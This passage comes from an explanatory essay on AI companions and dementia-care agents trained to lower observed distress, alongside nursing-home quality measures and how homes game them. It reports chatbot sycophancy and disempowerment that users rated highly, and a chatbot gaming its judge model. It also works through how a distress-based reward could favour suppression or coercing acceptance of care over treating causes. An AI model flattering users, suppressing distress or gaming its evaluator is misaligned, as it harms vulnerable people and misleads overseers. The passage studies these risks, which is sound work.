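The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how justified they had been and how willing they were to apologise or put things right.

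| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the chatbot's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences between people who got the flattering reply and people who got the critical one. Flattery reduced willingness to repair a real conflict by 10%, about a third of its effect in the first imagined conflict. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and they apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters after criticism and 50% after flattery.

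People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would get more flattery and fewer apologies, which the ratings did not measure.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference they found may come from criticism making people humbler. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include one. In a side experiment with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's point of view no less, after a single flattering conversation than after a neutral one. This suggests that criticism accounts for some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found, though the two teams measured different things.

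These studies show flattery rather than suppression. Guilt after a quarrel is a kind of distress caused by the damage to the friendship. The flattering chatbot eases the guilt without repairing the damage, so it is soothing in the sense used here. This is harmful because the guilt might have led to an apology.

### High ratings for conversations people may regret

Ratings from real conversations show a similar preference. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the team worked. They looked for "disempowerment", in which a chatbot could lead users into false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that depend on their values. The most common severe risk, distorting a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

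The team then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate. Those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average, for each of the three risks. The raters were self-selected, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. But if people had disliked this kind of help when they got it, we would expect their ratings to be lower.

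A smaller group of conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had acted against their values in this way had lower ratings than average. Those in which users had adopted a false belief had higher ratings than average, presumably because the users didn't know it was false. Ratings can therefore reflect only the harms that users have noticed.

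Developers seldom train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They often train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the full set. Unlike users, who seemed to prefer disempowering replies, the preference model selected neither for nor against them.

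Most of this is flattery or overreliance. The people in these conversations could still say what was wrong, and many got exactly what they asked for. The closest case to suppressing distress is when a false belief leaves a user grateful, because he then doesn't make a complaint he otherwise would have.

### Weeks with a companion

It takes weeks to find out whether a chatbot's companionship leaves people better off, as opposed to whether they like it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and encouraging of a relationship, and randomly assigned participants to them.

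The warm versions lifted people's mood by 2.5 points more per conversation than the cold ones, on a 100-point scale. At the first session people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. After the month there was no detectable difference in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or in social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). The intervals rule out all but a very small benefit or harm.

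Attachment did grow. People with the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more of them wanted AI companionship in future. In 23% of all participants, this sadness rose over the month while their liking for the chatbot fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person developed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. A developer who judged the companion by mood after each chat would choose a warm version and miss the sadness, which comes when the chat is over.

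Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar when they gave 1,364 Americans either 12 sessions of chatbot advice over three weeks or no chatbot. People with a flattering chatbot felt more understood by it than people with a neutral one, and this feeling grew. They spent just as much time with other people but were slightly less satisfied with those interactions, rating them 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70. In a separate test, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful.

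Loneliness is the outcome that matters most for products like ElliQ, and the results are mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They ended slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. For the same amount of use, people who spoke to ChatGPT were a little less lonely than people who typed, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Heavier users were lonelier overall, though this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

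Trials with a comparison group that had no chatbot are less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks with a companion chatbot to three weeks of word games and found no significant effect on loneliness. The chatbot users did report a stronger wish to connect with other people after one week and after two. This could help them if they acted on it, or it could mean the chatbot had left them wanting company.

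There is also little sign that AI companions do much harm to the average user. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) argues that companions lower well-being by reducing contact with people, but among those who kept using a chatbot, intensity of use did not directly predict later well-being.

However, Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student trial, told 404 Media that people do feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot. An hour of comfort is worth having for someone awake at three in the morning with nobody to call, even if it changes nothing by the end of the month. None of these trials was designed for housebound people in their eighties, who may have fewer alternatives than students and more to gain.

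In the terms used here, the companions soothed people without relieving their loneliness. They did not suppress it, because participants could still report it on a questionnaire, which is how the researchers found out. A woman with severe dementia could not fill in that questionnaire, so anyone judging her companion would have only her improved mood as evidence.

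## AI care agents rewarded for lowering distress

A developer training a carer for people who can't fill in a questionnaire has to reward something others can observe. Song and colleagues built a dementia carer as a practice partner for students, and it learned from the distress a simulated patient showed. They published its training method, T²-GRPO, in June 2026. The carer closely resembles the invented one for the woman who cries at six, so its design shows which parts of the argument about suppression apply to a real system.

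### The simulated patient

The patient is a second language model, DemMA. Song, Wu and colleagues (*DemMA*, 2026) trained it on 2,709 synthetic conversations covering nine types of dementia. Each simulated patient has a life story, other illnesses, a personality and a pattern of memory loss. With every reply, DemMA also labels what the patient is doing, such as sighing, lowering her head or crying, because people with advanced dementia often show through their behavior what they can't say.

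Dementia experts gave the simulated patients an average of 3.7 out of 5 for realism, while language-model judges gave them 4.15 to 4.29. The experts thought the main weakness was the match between the patients' actions and their words and condition. This matters because T²-GRPO calculates its turn-by-turn rewards mostly from the action labels. DemMA also doesn't model the effects of medication, so a better-timed painkiller would not reliably ease a simulated patient's hip pain.

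Song and colleagues prepared 1,200 opening situations and kept 200 for testing. In each, the patient is mistaken about something, such as what time it is or whether she has taken her pills, and the carer has a task to complete, such as getting her to eat, wash or go to bed. The carer has up to ten turns. Its instructions describe ten techniques, including investigating the behaviour, changing the subject and telling a comforting lie. During training, the system tries each situation ten times and compares the attempts.

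### Turning signs into rewards

After each reply from the patient, fixed rules convert the labels into a distress tier from 0 to 3. Crying, groaning in pain and covering the ears add 3 points each. Eighteen milder signs, such as frowning, fidgeting and a vacant expression, add 1 each, and so does a phrase like "leave me alone". Smiling, laughing and pleased surprise each subtract 1. Totals above 3 count as 3, and totals below 0 count as 0.

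A separate tier measures resistance to care. Pushing the carer away, throwing things or slapping the table scores 3. Shaking the head or refusing in words scores 2, hesitation or several seconds of silence scores 1, and anything else scores 0.

| What the patient does | Distress tier | Resistance tier |
|---|---|---|
| Cries and pushes the carer away | 3 | 3 |
| Groans in pain but nods | 3 | 0 |
| Shakes her head and says "I don't want a bath" | 1 | 2 |
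| Stares blankly and says nothing for several seconds | 1 | 1 |
| Nods, with no other sign | 0 | 0 |

The reward at each turn is the fall in each tier since the turn before. If $D_t$ is the distress tier after turn $t$ and $R_t$ the resistance tier, the two rewards are

$$r^D_t = D_{t-1} - D_t, \qquad r^R_t = R_{t-1} - R_t$$

Suppose a patient's distress goes from 3 to 1, then up to 2, then down to 0. The carer earns 2, −1 and 2, which makes 3. The total always equals the first tier minus the last, because the tiers in between cancel out:

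$$(3-1) + (1-2) + (2-0) = 3 - 0$$

A carer therefore can't earn extra points by upsetting a patient and calming her down again. All ten attempts at a situation begin with the same upset patient, so their totals differ only by how distressed she looks at the end.

At each turn, the training method ranks the ten attempts by how far distress fell at that turn and converts the ranks to numbers between −1 and 1, rather than simply adding up these points. A question that upsets the patient now but helps her two turns later therefore loses points when the carer asks it, and a later reply gets the credit. Suppose that in one attempt the carer asks the patient where it hurts and her distress rises by one tier, while in the other nine it stays the same. The question scores −1 and the other nine replies score about 0.11 each.

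The three rewards for the whole conversation can outweigh that loss. The method also converts these to ranks between −1 and 1, then adds them to the score of every turn. If the attempt that asked the painful question ranked best of the ten on all three, the question would score +2, before counting any change in resistance.

### Rewards and penalties for the whole conversation

A larger language model reads each finished conversation and scores the outcome, the carer's manner and the patient's final state. The outcome is worth up to 8 points, including 3 for progress with the task, such as the patient agreeing to take her pills or accepting a specific later time. The carer loses 2 points if the patient ends in clear distress, and 2 for spending more than three turns in a row on unproductive small talk.

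The carer can also earn up to 8 points for its manner by treating the patient as a person, avoiding threats and admitting when it isn't sure. It loses 3 points for agreeing with something it knows to be false, for example by telling a patient she has taken a pill when she hasn't, unless severe distress justifies a comforting lie. This deduction discourages the flattery that models learned from users' ratings. The carer can earn up to 4 more points depending on how calm and cooperative the patient is over the last three turns.

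A separate safety check looks for serious violations, such as agreeing to a dangerous plan or threatening a patient who is already upset. A single violation sets the carer's score to −16 at every turn of that conversation; otherwise, no turn can score below −5. Unlike ordinary Group Relative Policy Optimization, T²-GRPO applies this penalty after the ranking, which keeps it at full size.

The check covers demeaning language towards distressed patients, so it would probably catch a carer that told a crying woman she was upsetting the others, but probably not one that said "Let's not worry about that now."

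### How well the carer did

In the test situations, the trained carer scored 0.82 out of 1 for quality of care, and 2.1% of its conversations contained a serious violation. The best rival training method scored 0.74, with violations in 7.6%. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, scored 0.66, with violations in 8.9%. Another company's language model did the scoring.

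Song and colleagues also added the parts of their method to the best rival one at a time. Adding only the turn-by-turn rewards raised quality from 0.74 to 0.78 and slightly reduced violations, from 7.6% to 7.1%. Adding only the safety check cut violations to 2.8% but lowered quality to 0.72. With the rewards alone, rewarding visible calm did not make the carer more likely to threaten or endanger patients. This is evidence against the crudest version of the worry, though the safety check wasn't designed to detect gentle suppression.

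Six caregivers and four experts in the field compared the new carer's written replies with those of other systems. They judged 400 pairs, with three votes on each, and preferred the new carer to every other system. They agreed only moderately with one another. In comparisons with GPT-5.4, some gave more weight to natural conversation and others to calming the patient and making progress with the task.

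The carer improved most on a scale that tracks how the patient's emotions and behaviour change during the conversation, scoring 0.83 against 0.71. Song and colleagues expected this, because the distress and resistance tiers track the same changes. The gain is therefore good evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that it would make patients better off.

The team also checked the automatic distress tiers against human ratings. Three annotators assigned tiers to 300 of the simulated patients' turns and matched the automatic tier 79% of the time. Because the annotators used the same definitions as the automatic rules, this shows that the rules detect the signs of distress fairly well, but not whether those signs match what a patient feels.

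### What the rewards can't distinguish

Song and colleagues accept that the patient's true welfare is hidden from the carer, but the reward they give the carer each turn still depends on signs of that welfare. They report no case of the carer suppressing distress and no test for it, so the problems below are inferences from the design.

If a crying woman falls silent and stares at the wall, her distress tier drops from 3 to 1 and the AI carer earns 2 points, regardless of why she stopped crying. This scoring system is still better than the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, on which a silent, staring woman can get the best possible score, because the carer has a reason to keep trying until she stops staring. But the carer would also earn full marks for a woman who has given up and nods at everything.

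None of the training rewards depends on finding out what is wrong. The test scores come closer, because they include whether the carer understood what was troubling the patient and dealt with the concerns she expressed. But the carer would lose no points for missing a painful hip she never mentioned. Song and colleagues say another of their test scales covers whether the carer identifies the patient's underlying need, but its five questions are about politeness, putting her at ease, listening, honesty and whether the care inspires confidence.

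Rewarding a fall in resistance also rewards getting people to accept care they don't want. With the woman who disliked the shower spray, a carer that talked her into the shower would get the same credit for reduced resistance as one that suggested pouring the water from a cup. Even a calm shake of the head counts as resistance, so the carer is also rewarded for reducing ordinary refusals.

There are still good reasons to reward cooperation. A woman who refuses her heart medicine because she wrongly believes she has taken it needs someone to persuade her. The outcome score also gives as many points for agreeing on a later time as for immediate agreement, so the carer has less reason to insist. If the carer accepts a refusal for good, it can still earn points for a calm ending, but it misses the three points for progress.

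A bigger problem could arise if a developer used the same reward with a real resident and added it up over a month. Suppose the woman with the painful hip starts every evening at tier 3. A carer that soothes her to tier 0 each time earns 3 points an evening, or 90 over 30 evenings. A carer that gets her painkiller rescheduled on the first evening earns 3 points that day and nothing afterwards, because she no longer starts the evening upset. Training on the monthly total would favour soothing her every evening over getting her pain treated.

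Scoring over a longer period doesn't help as it did in the earlier example, because the carer earns points only when distress falls and so has an incentive for the patient to become upset first. Subtracting points when her distress returns the next day would remove this incentive. The published system doesn't have this problem because its simulated conversations are independent of one another, but that also means the carer gains nothing by preventing distress the next day.

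### Rewarding a simulated user's feelings

A simulator can also report an invented person's feelings directly, so the developer can base the reward on those instead of on tears. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Tencent trained a small chatbot this way to comfort simulated users with troubles such as academic stress or a quarrel. After each reply, the simulator reasons about how the user would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so a final score of 80 gives a reward of 0.8.

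A chatbot scored on how a simulated user feels gains nothing by silencing the user unless the user also feels better. This is an advantage over scoring visible distress, but it works only in simulation, because nobody can read such a score from a real person.

The chatbot's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, though the test used the same kind of simulated user as the training. It praised and empathized much more, but still rarely gave advice or analyzed the user's problem. Wang and colleagues think it learned genuine empathy and avoided "low-effort shortcuts" such as giving advice. They may be right about troubles that nobody can fix. But telling the woman with the painful hip to call the nurse might be the most useful thing a chatbot could say. The chatbot did get better at giving advice. Its advice lowered simulated users' moods at the start of training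 and raised them by the end.

This reward favours soothing. It can also favour relief, but only if the simulated user would feel the benefit within the conversation, which lasts at most ten turns.

Wang and colleagues also trained chatbots on users who were harder to please and less open about their feelings and needs. These chatbots did worse, even when tested on the same kind of reserved user. The best scored 44.7, while one trained on more open users scored 59.6. The team suspects that reserved users gave the chatbot too little feedback to learn from. If so, training an AI carer on realistic simulations of people with advanced dementia, who can express even less, may be even harder.

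Other researchers have changed when the reward arrives or what it favours. *MICA* (2026) describes a support agent that earns points at each turn for moving a simulated user closer to an ideal emotional state, much as T²-GRPO rewards each fall in distress. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a person may need reassurance first and practical guidance later, so a reward with fixed priorities won't suit the whole conversation. That seems right for the woman who cries at six. She might find it easier to answer a question about her hip once someone has comforted her.

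In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot using a separate model, which they had trained to infer from the conversation so far what a user needs. The chatbot earns a point when that model rates its reply above a reference answer. They distrust what people say about their own needs, because someone who claims to like enthusiastic replies may want calm, practical help when under stress.

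A judge like this could reward a carer for asking about a painful hip even if the question upset the woman. But it could be wrong about what she needs, and her reaction would not correct it. The judge picked the better reply in 93% of tests with familiar kinds of material, but in only 69% when another model had written the replies.

A chatbot can also learn to game the model that judges it. Zhang and colleagues wanted their chatbot to sound human, and at first used an existing language model to judge whether it did. The reward kept rising while the chatbot's replies became strange, so they trained their own judge. They gave one version of that judge only the reply, without the conversation before it, and the chatbot learned to sound natural while making less sense.

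### Companions in memory care

These three systems learned from simulated or written conversations, but companies have also tried AI companions with people who have dementia, mostly in small pilots. One operator of memory care homes in Oregon gave 18 residents a companion called Kathy for 65 days. Provider Magazine's *The Promise of AI Companions in Memory Care*, an article by managers of the operator and the software company, reports that one resident's anxiety episodes fell by more than half. Kathy had also suggested changes to the resident's lighting and temperature, which may have removed a cause of the anxiety.

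The article doesn't say who counted the episodes or give a comparable figure for the whole group. Kathy also wrote daily reports for staff on residents' emotions and health, so some of the evidence staff could use to judge the companion came from the companion itself.

A later pilot at the same operator followed 21 residents for 29 days and kept better track of causes. According to Provider Magazine, staff recorded each resident's mood every day, any as-needed drugs, and whatever seemed to have upset the resident. Low moods usually followed something understandable, such as pain, constipation, noise or help with personal care. Most of the as-needed drugs were for pain and other physical discomfort, and psychiatric drugs were rare. A home with such records has a much better chance of noticing a painful hip than one that records only mood.

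The mood scores are less useful. Staff used a scale from −2 to +2, but the article gives some residents an average as high as 2.5, which is impossible. Even if the overall average of 1.97 is correct, it leaves almost no room for improvement. Staff notes about residents in a good mood often included the words "redirectable" and "cooperative", which describe how easy someone is to look after. Some residents who never used the companion also had positive moods. The pilot had no comparison group, and its authors, who again came from the two companies, say the findings aren't definitive.

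Residents used the companion for an average of 47.8 minutes a day in the first pilot, but for only 46.5 minutes over the whole 29 days of the second. The second group may have been less interested, or the two pilots may have measured use differently.

People with milder dementia can say what they think of an AI companion. Eight people with early-stage dementia used one called MindTalker for about a month, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*. They liked its novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversations.

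A longer study began in California in May 2026. UC Davis (2026) describes plans to follow up to 25 memory care residents for a year as they live with Abi, a humanoid robot that talks, sings and plays games. University researchers watch daily care and listen to staff and families to learn what happens "after the novelty fades". A year should be long enough to see whether any calm lasts, but because the study is observational, it can't show how the same residents would have fared without the robot.

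### Trials of robots

PARO, a robot seal like the one discussed earlier, has had far more testing than any conversational companion. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026), Japanese group homes put the seal out for an hour either once or three times a week. After a month, senior care workers' ratings of the burden on staff had improved by 3.3 points more in the homes that used it three times a week. Their ratings of residents' symptoms had also improved by 2.0 points more in those homes, but that difference could be due to chance.

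Staff burden and residents' symptoms both improved by about 5.5% of the maximum score, which is 60 points for burden and 36 for symptoms. The trial can't settle whether the seal helped staff more than residents, because the pandemic ended it early, with 85 people in the analysis instead of the planned 147. It also had no group without a seal, and the care workers who gave the ratings presumably knew how often their home used the seal.

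Observed signs are also an uncertain guide to pain. *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores* (Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in hospital patients with dementia or delirium, in which researchers scored pain every 20 minutes from signs such as groaning and facial expression. A patient stroking the robot seal may groan less because the distraction eases her pain, or because she is occupied but hurts as much as before. An earlier American trial cited by Inoue and colleagues found that PARO reduced the need for both psychiatric drugs and painkillers. Using fewer sedatives would usually be welcome, but the drop in painkillers might mean either that residents were in less pain or that staff noticed less of it.

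Step counts can be just as ambiguous. In an Australian trial included in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, armbands showed that steps fell more, by day and by night, among residents who had PARO sessions. Fewer steps at night may mean better sleep, but fewer by day could mean either a drop in restless pacing or a loss of interest in going anywhere.

Together, the trials show at most a modest benefit. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* reports an analysis of 14 studies in which robots reduced agitation by about 0.4 standard deviations and improved mood by a similar amount, but did not clearly change quality of life. The better mood suggests that the robots did more than quieten people. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reports a newer analysis of 34 trials, some with children, that found no reliable effect on agitation,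 depression or quality of life. The only reliable improvement was in a combined measure of psychiatric symptoms, and it usually lost significance when any one of the six studies behind it was left out. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use of care robots.

Researchers are now asking clinicians what such robots should say. In *Evaluation of Personas and Daily Activity Maps to Inform Clinical Care*, a psychiatrist suggests telling a man who wants to go home that he is safe, without arguing about where he is. He also warns against trying to talk someone out of wearing a heavy jacket on a hot day, because people want to decide for themselves how to dress. Following that advice removes a cause of agitation. For a woman who hates having her incontinence pad changed, a nurse in the same study recommends telling her afterward that you love her, because it calms her.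 This is kind when the nurse has been as gentle as she can. A robot rewarded only for how quickly the woman calms down would learn to say it whether or not the change had hurt her.

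## Reforms that tried to tell welfare from quiet

A robot rewarded for calming a woman quickly may look as kind as a good nurse if the only check is whether she is calm. Regulators and researchers have faced the same problem with nursing homes for decades. They have tried collecting data from outside the home, asking residents how they are, watching for pleasure as well as distress, and training staff to treat the causes of distress. Each approach picks up something the older scores missed but can still be gamed.

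### Auditing the diagnoses

CMS began routine audits of schizophrenia diagnoses in early 2023, because homes had been using false ones to remove residents from the antipsychotic measure. CMS searches the MDS for suspicious patterns and asks the homes it selects for records that support the diagnoses. LeadingAge's *CMS Shares Additional Information on Schizophrenia Audits* reports that if a home fails, CMS cuts its quality-measure rating to one star for six months, which takes a star off its overall rating. CMS also withholds the home's antipsychotic rate from the public for a year. A home that admits its errors can skip the audit and receive a lesser penalty.

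CMS told McKnight's Long-Term Care News that it contacted "hundreds" of homes in the first year and that about half admitted to wrong diagnoses. Where auditors found errors in the other homes, the records generally lacked a proper psychiatric evaluation. This is strong evidence of bad coding in the selected homes, though some may have admitted errors mainly to get the lesser penalty. The form had no space to explain that a home specialised in mental illness. Some honest homes also struggled to find decades-old psychiatric records for residents who had been ill since their youth.

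The penalty is small compared with what a home could gain. Suppose false diagnoses raised a home's quality measures to five stars, and so its overall rating by one star, for two years. If it then failed an audit and lost a star for six months, it would have had the extra star for four times as long as it was a star short. The attention that follows may deter homes more, since CMS keeps monitoring every home it selects and tells the state's inspectors.

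In March 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that CMS publish the audit findings and consider bigger fines. It also wanted CMS to look for homes that often "correct" old assessments to add a schizophrenia diagnosis, and for patterns across homes with the same owner. CMS replied that it already audits homes and can fine them for falsifying assessments, and asked for the recommendation to be closed. The recommendation remains open, with an update due in May 2027, according to the office's website.

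Audits also do little for the residents who were misdiagnosed. Fortune (2023) reported that when the audits began, officials said CMS had no immediate plans to intervene in these residents' care or tell their relatives. A home's star rating can therefore fall while a resident stays on the drug and keeps the wrong diagnosis.

### Adding insurance claims

On January 28, 2026, CMS began publishing an antipsychotic rate that no longer depends only on what nursing homes report. The new measure counts a resident if the MDS or an insurance record shows an antipsychotic. It leaves out a resident with schizophrenia only if insurance records support the diagnosis. Insurance records are closer to an independent channel, meaning a source of information about a person that the carer neither produces nor controls.

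The change raised the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%, according to CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025). This increase of 2.3 percentage points is close to the two to three points that gaming and other distortions seemed to account for in 2019. But some of the increase comes from the longer period measured, not gaming. The old measure covered seven days, while the new one includes any antipsychotic that a pharmacy supplied during the quarter, so it also counts residents who took one briefly.

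The invented home from earlier shows what the new measure can and can't detect. Of its 100 residents, 30 were on antipsychotics, including five who really had schizophrenia. The last row shows the other home, which took 20 residents off the drugs by finding out what was upsetting them.

| | Old measure | New measure |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| After 12 false diagnoses | 15.7% | 26.3% |
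| After 8 changes of drug as well | 6.0% | 17.9% |
| The home that dealt with causes | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Under the old measure, a family would have seen almost no difference between the two homes, while the new one shows a clear difference. But the first home still gets credit for changing eight people's sedatives, and its rate would be zero if it had changed the drugs of all 25 counted residents.

CMS had a chance to consider this problem in 2023, when its contractor Acumen consulted a panel of experts. According to Acumen's *Refinement of the Nursing Home (NH) Antipsychotic Medication Measures TEP Summary Report* (2023), panellists asked for carbamazepine, an anticonvulsant, to be removed from the list of drugs they were shown because it isn't an antipsychotic. That is correct, but a measure that counts only antipsychotics does nothing to discourage a switch to anticonvulsants.

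Inspections may have closed part of that gap. The geriatric psychiatrist Amita Patel says stricter guidance that took effect in April 2025 made it harder to use anticonvulsants and antidepressants (Alliance for Aging Research podcast, *Improving Access to Patient-Centered Care With Chad Worz and Dr. Amita Patel*, 2025). She adds that homes still use benzodiazepines, which she considers more dangerous.

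Claims data can also mislead. Provider Magazine describes a resident with dementia whose home manages her behaviour without drugs. She goes to hospital in an emergency, gets an antipsychotic there and returns two days later with a prescription. If the pharmacy fills it before the home can cancel it, she counts as receiving an antipsychotic for the whole quarter, even if she never takes a tablet. The same article advises homes to have doctors review diagnoses such as schizophrenia during visits so that they appear on the claim. Honest homes need to do this for residents who really are ill, but a dishonest doctor could also do it for residents who aren't. He would then be putting a false diagnosis on a bill to the government.

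In the new calculation, CMS also wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia. It planned to correct the affected homes' rates on April 29, 2026, and to reset the points system for the measure, according to WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation*. For those homes, a rise in the published rate in January would not have been evidence of a change in care.

### Asking the resident

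Insurance claims don't record whether a resident is miserable. Until 2010, American nursing homes judged this largely by having staff observe residents. Under the current assessment, MDS 3.0, staff ask residents about their mood, their pain and what matters to them in daily life. Saliba and Buchanan (2008), who led its development, tested it in *Development and Validation of a Revised Nursing Home Assessment Tool*. Most residents could answer the questions, including many with some memory loss, and their answers about mood matched a research interview better than the old staff ratings did.

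Asking residents directly whether they feel down was an improvement for those who are sad but no trouble to anyone, because staff who watch for disruption may miss them. But the person asking still works for the home. If the aide who asks about a resident's mood also scolds her for crying, she may well say she is fine. Staff also decide which residents can't be understood and need an observer's rating instead.

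Interviews can also fail when staff rely on them for people who can't answer. In the Maryland study, staff who asked residents about pain found it about half as often as researchers who watched the residents move. A home that interviews everyone the same way could therefore report less pain among the people least able to describe it.

CMS once used residents' answers about pain in its nursing home star ratings, but dropped those measures in October 2019 because it was worried about opioids. It took the pain questions out of its hospital survey over the same concern. Homes still ask residents about pain, but their ratings no longer suffer if many report it.

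Australia gives residents' views much more weight. Since April 2023 its homes have had to report residents' quality of life and experience of care every quarter. The quality-of-life questionnaire has six items, on mobility, pain, emotional well-being, independence, relationships and activities. The experience questionnaire includes a question on whether residents feel comfortable making a complaint, so a home where people are afraid to complain could score poorly for that rather than well for having few complaints.

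Homes collect those answers themselves, and relatives or staff can answer for residents who can't. A third of the overall Australian star rating comes from a separate survey, in which outside interviewers speak to a sample of residents in each home. These interviewers are harder for a home to influence, but small samples make the results unreliable. If they speak to six people in a home of 60, one unhappy resident changes the result by 17 percentage points.

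It is hard to say how much either country's interviews have improved care, because every home had to adopt them at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. The interviews also can't detect lowered expectations. The woman who stopped asking to go into the garden might sincerely say she is satisfied with her activities.

### Watching for pleasure and interest

People with severe dementia may be unable to answer any of these questions, but their faces and movements still show a good deal about how they feel. Most scales for observers list only bad signs, which is why a sedated woman can get a perfect score on the Cohen-Mansfield inventory. The psychologist M. Powell Lawton designed one that also includes good signs, described in *Observed Affect in Nursing Home Residents with Alzheimer's Disease* (Lawton, Van Haitsma and Klapper, 1996).

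The observer watches a resident for ten minutes and notes how long she shows each of a few emotions, including pleasure and interest as well as anger, anxiety and sadness. Pleasure might show in a smile or a gentle touch, and interest in eyes that follow what is going on. A sedated woman would show no anger or sadness, but also no pleasure and very little interest. Someone enjoying a song would show pleasure, although both people would score the minimum for agitation.

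Dementia Care Mapping, which Tom Kitwood and Kathleen Bredin developed at the University of Bradford, does something similar over several hours. A trained observer sits in the shared rooms and, every five minutes, records what a few residents are doing and how each one seems. The observer scores mood and engagement from −5 (great distress) to +5 (great happiness or absorption). A withdrawn resident gets a negative score even if she is silent. The observer also notes how staff treat residents, then goes through the results with the staff so they can change what they do.

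Trials of mapping disagree. The *Caring for Aged Dementia Care Resident Study* (Chenoweth, King and colleagues, 2009) compared mapping with usual care and with training in person-centred care at 15 sites in Sydney. Compared with usual care, agitation was about 11 points lower with mapping and about 14 points lower with the training. A later, larger trial in 50 English homes, by Surr, Holloway and colleagues, found no reliable benefit. Only about a quarter of the homes assigned to mapping carried out more than one round, so the English trial is better evidence of whether ordinary homes will keep mapping up than of whether it works when they do.

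The time this takes is a serious obstacle for a regulator. An observer who spends six hours with five residents gives each of them far more attention than an annual inspection can. If a home used its own staff instead, they would be judging their colleagues and could pick a good afternoon, such as the one when the musician visits. Observers usually can't enter private rooms, where staff wash and change residents and where most of Marjorie Tingley's incidents would have taken place.

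The woman who cries at six shows pleasure and interest when the aide sits with her over old photographs, and that half hour deserves a good score. But even a perfect observer would give much the same score whether or not anyone had treated her hip. These scales can distinguish soothing distress from suppressing it, but not from relieving it, so someone still has to look for the cause.

### Training staff to look for causes

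The WHELD programme tried to change the care itself. *Impact of Person-Centred Care Training and Person-Centred Activities* (Ballard, Corbett and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of the programme in 69 British nursing homes with 847 residents. WHELD trained some staff in each home to lead their colleagues in learning about each resident's history and needs. These staff also planned activities and conversation to suit each person, aiming for an hour a week, and prompted doctors to review antipsychotics.

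After nine months, agitation on the Cohen-Mansfield inventory was 4.3 points lower than in homes with usual care (confidence interval 1.2 to 7.4). The reduction was about the same as in the Dutch trial, where staff learned to search for causes, and only a little smaller than that of brexpiprazole against a placebo. Quality of life also improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the residents were not just quieter, at least in the judgement of the staff who answered questions about them.

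Those staff knew whether their home was in the programme, which may have made them more generous. But the researchers also observed the staff, and saw about a fifth more positive interactions with residents in homes running WHELD. About a third of the residents did not complete the trial, many because they died, as expected in a group this frail.

WHELD made residents' lives somewhat better, but antipsychotic use was low in both groups at the start and hardly changed. Anyone judging a home by its antipsychotic rate would have missed the improvement.

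The programme depends on somebody knowing the residents, for example that one man used to repair clocks and that another hates bingo. A regulator could not ensure this just by ordering an hour of conversation a week and counting the hours, because staff could turn on a television in the lounge and log it as an activity for 20 people.

### What happens when the drugs stop

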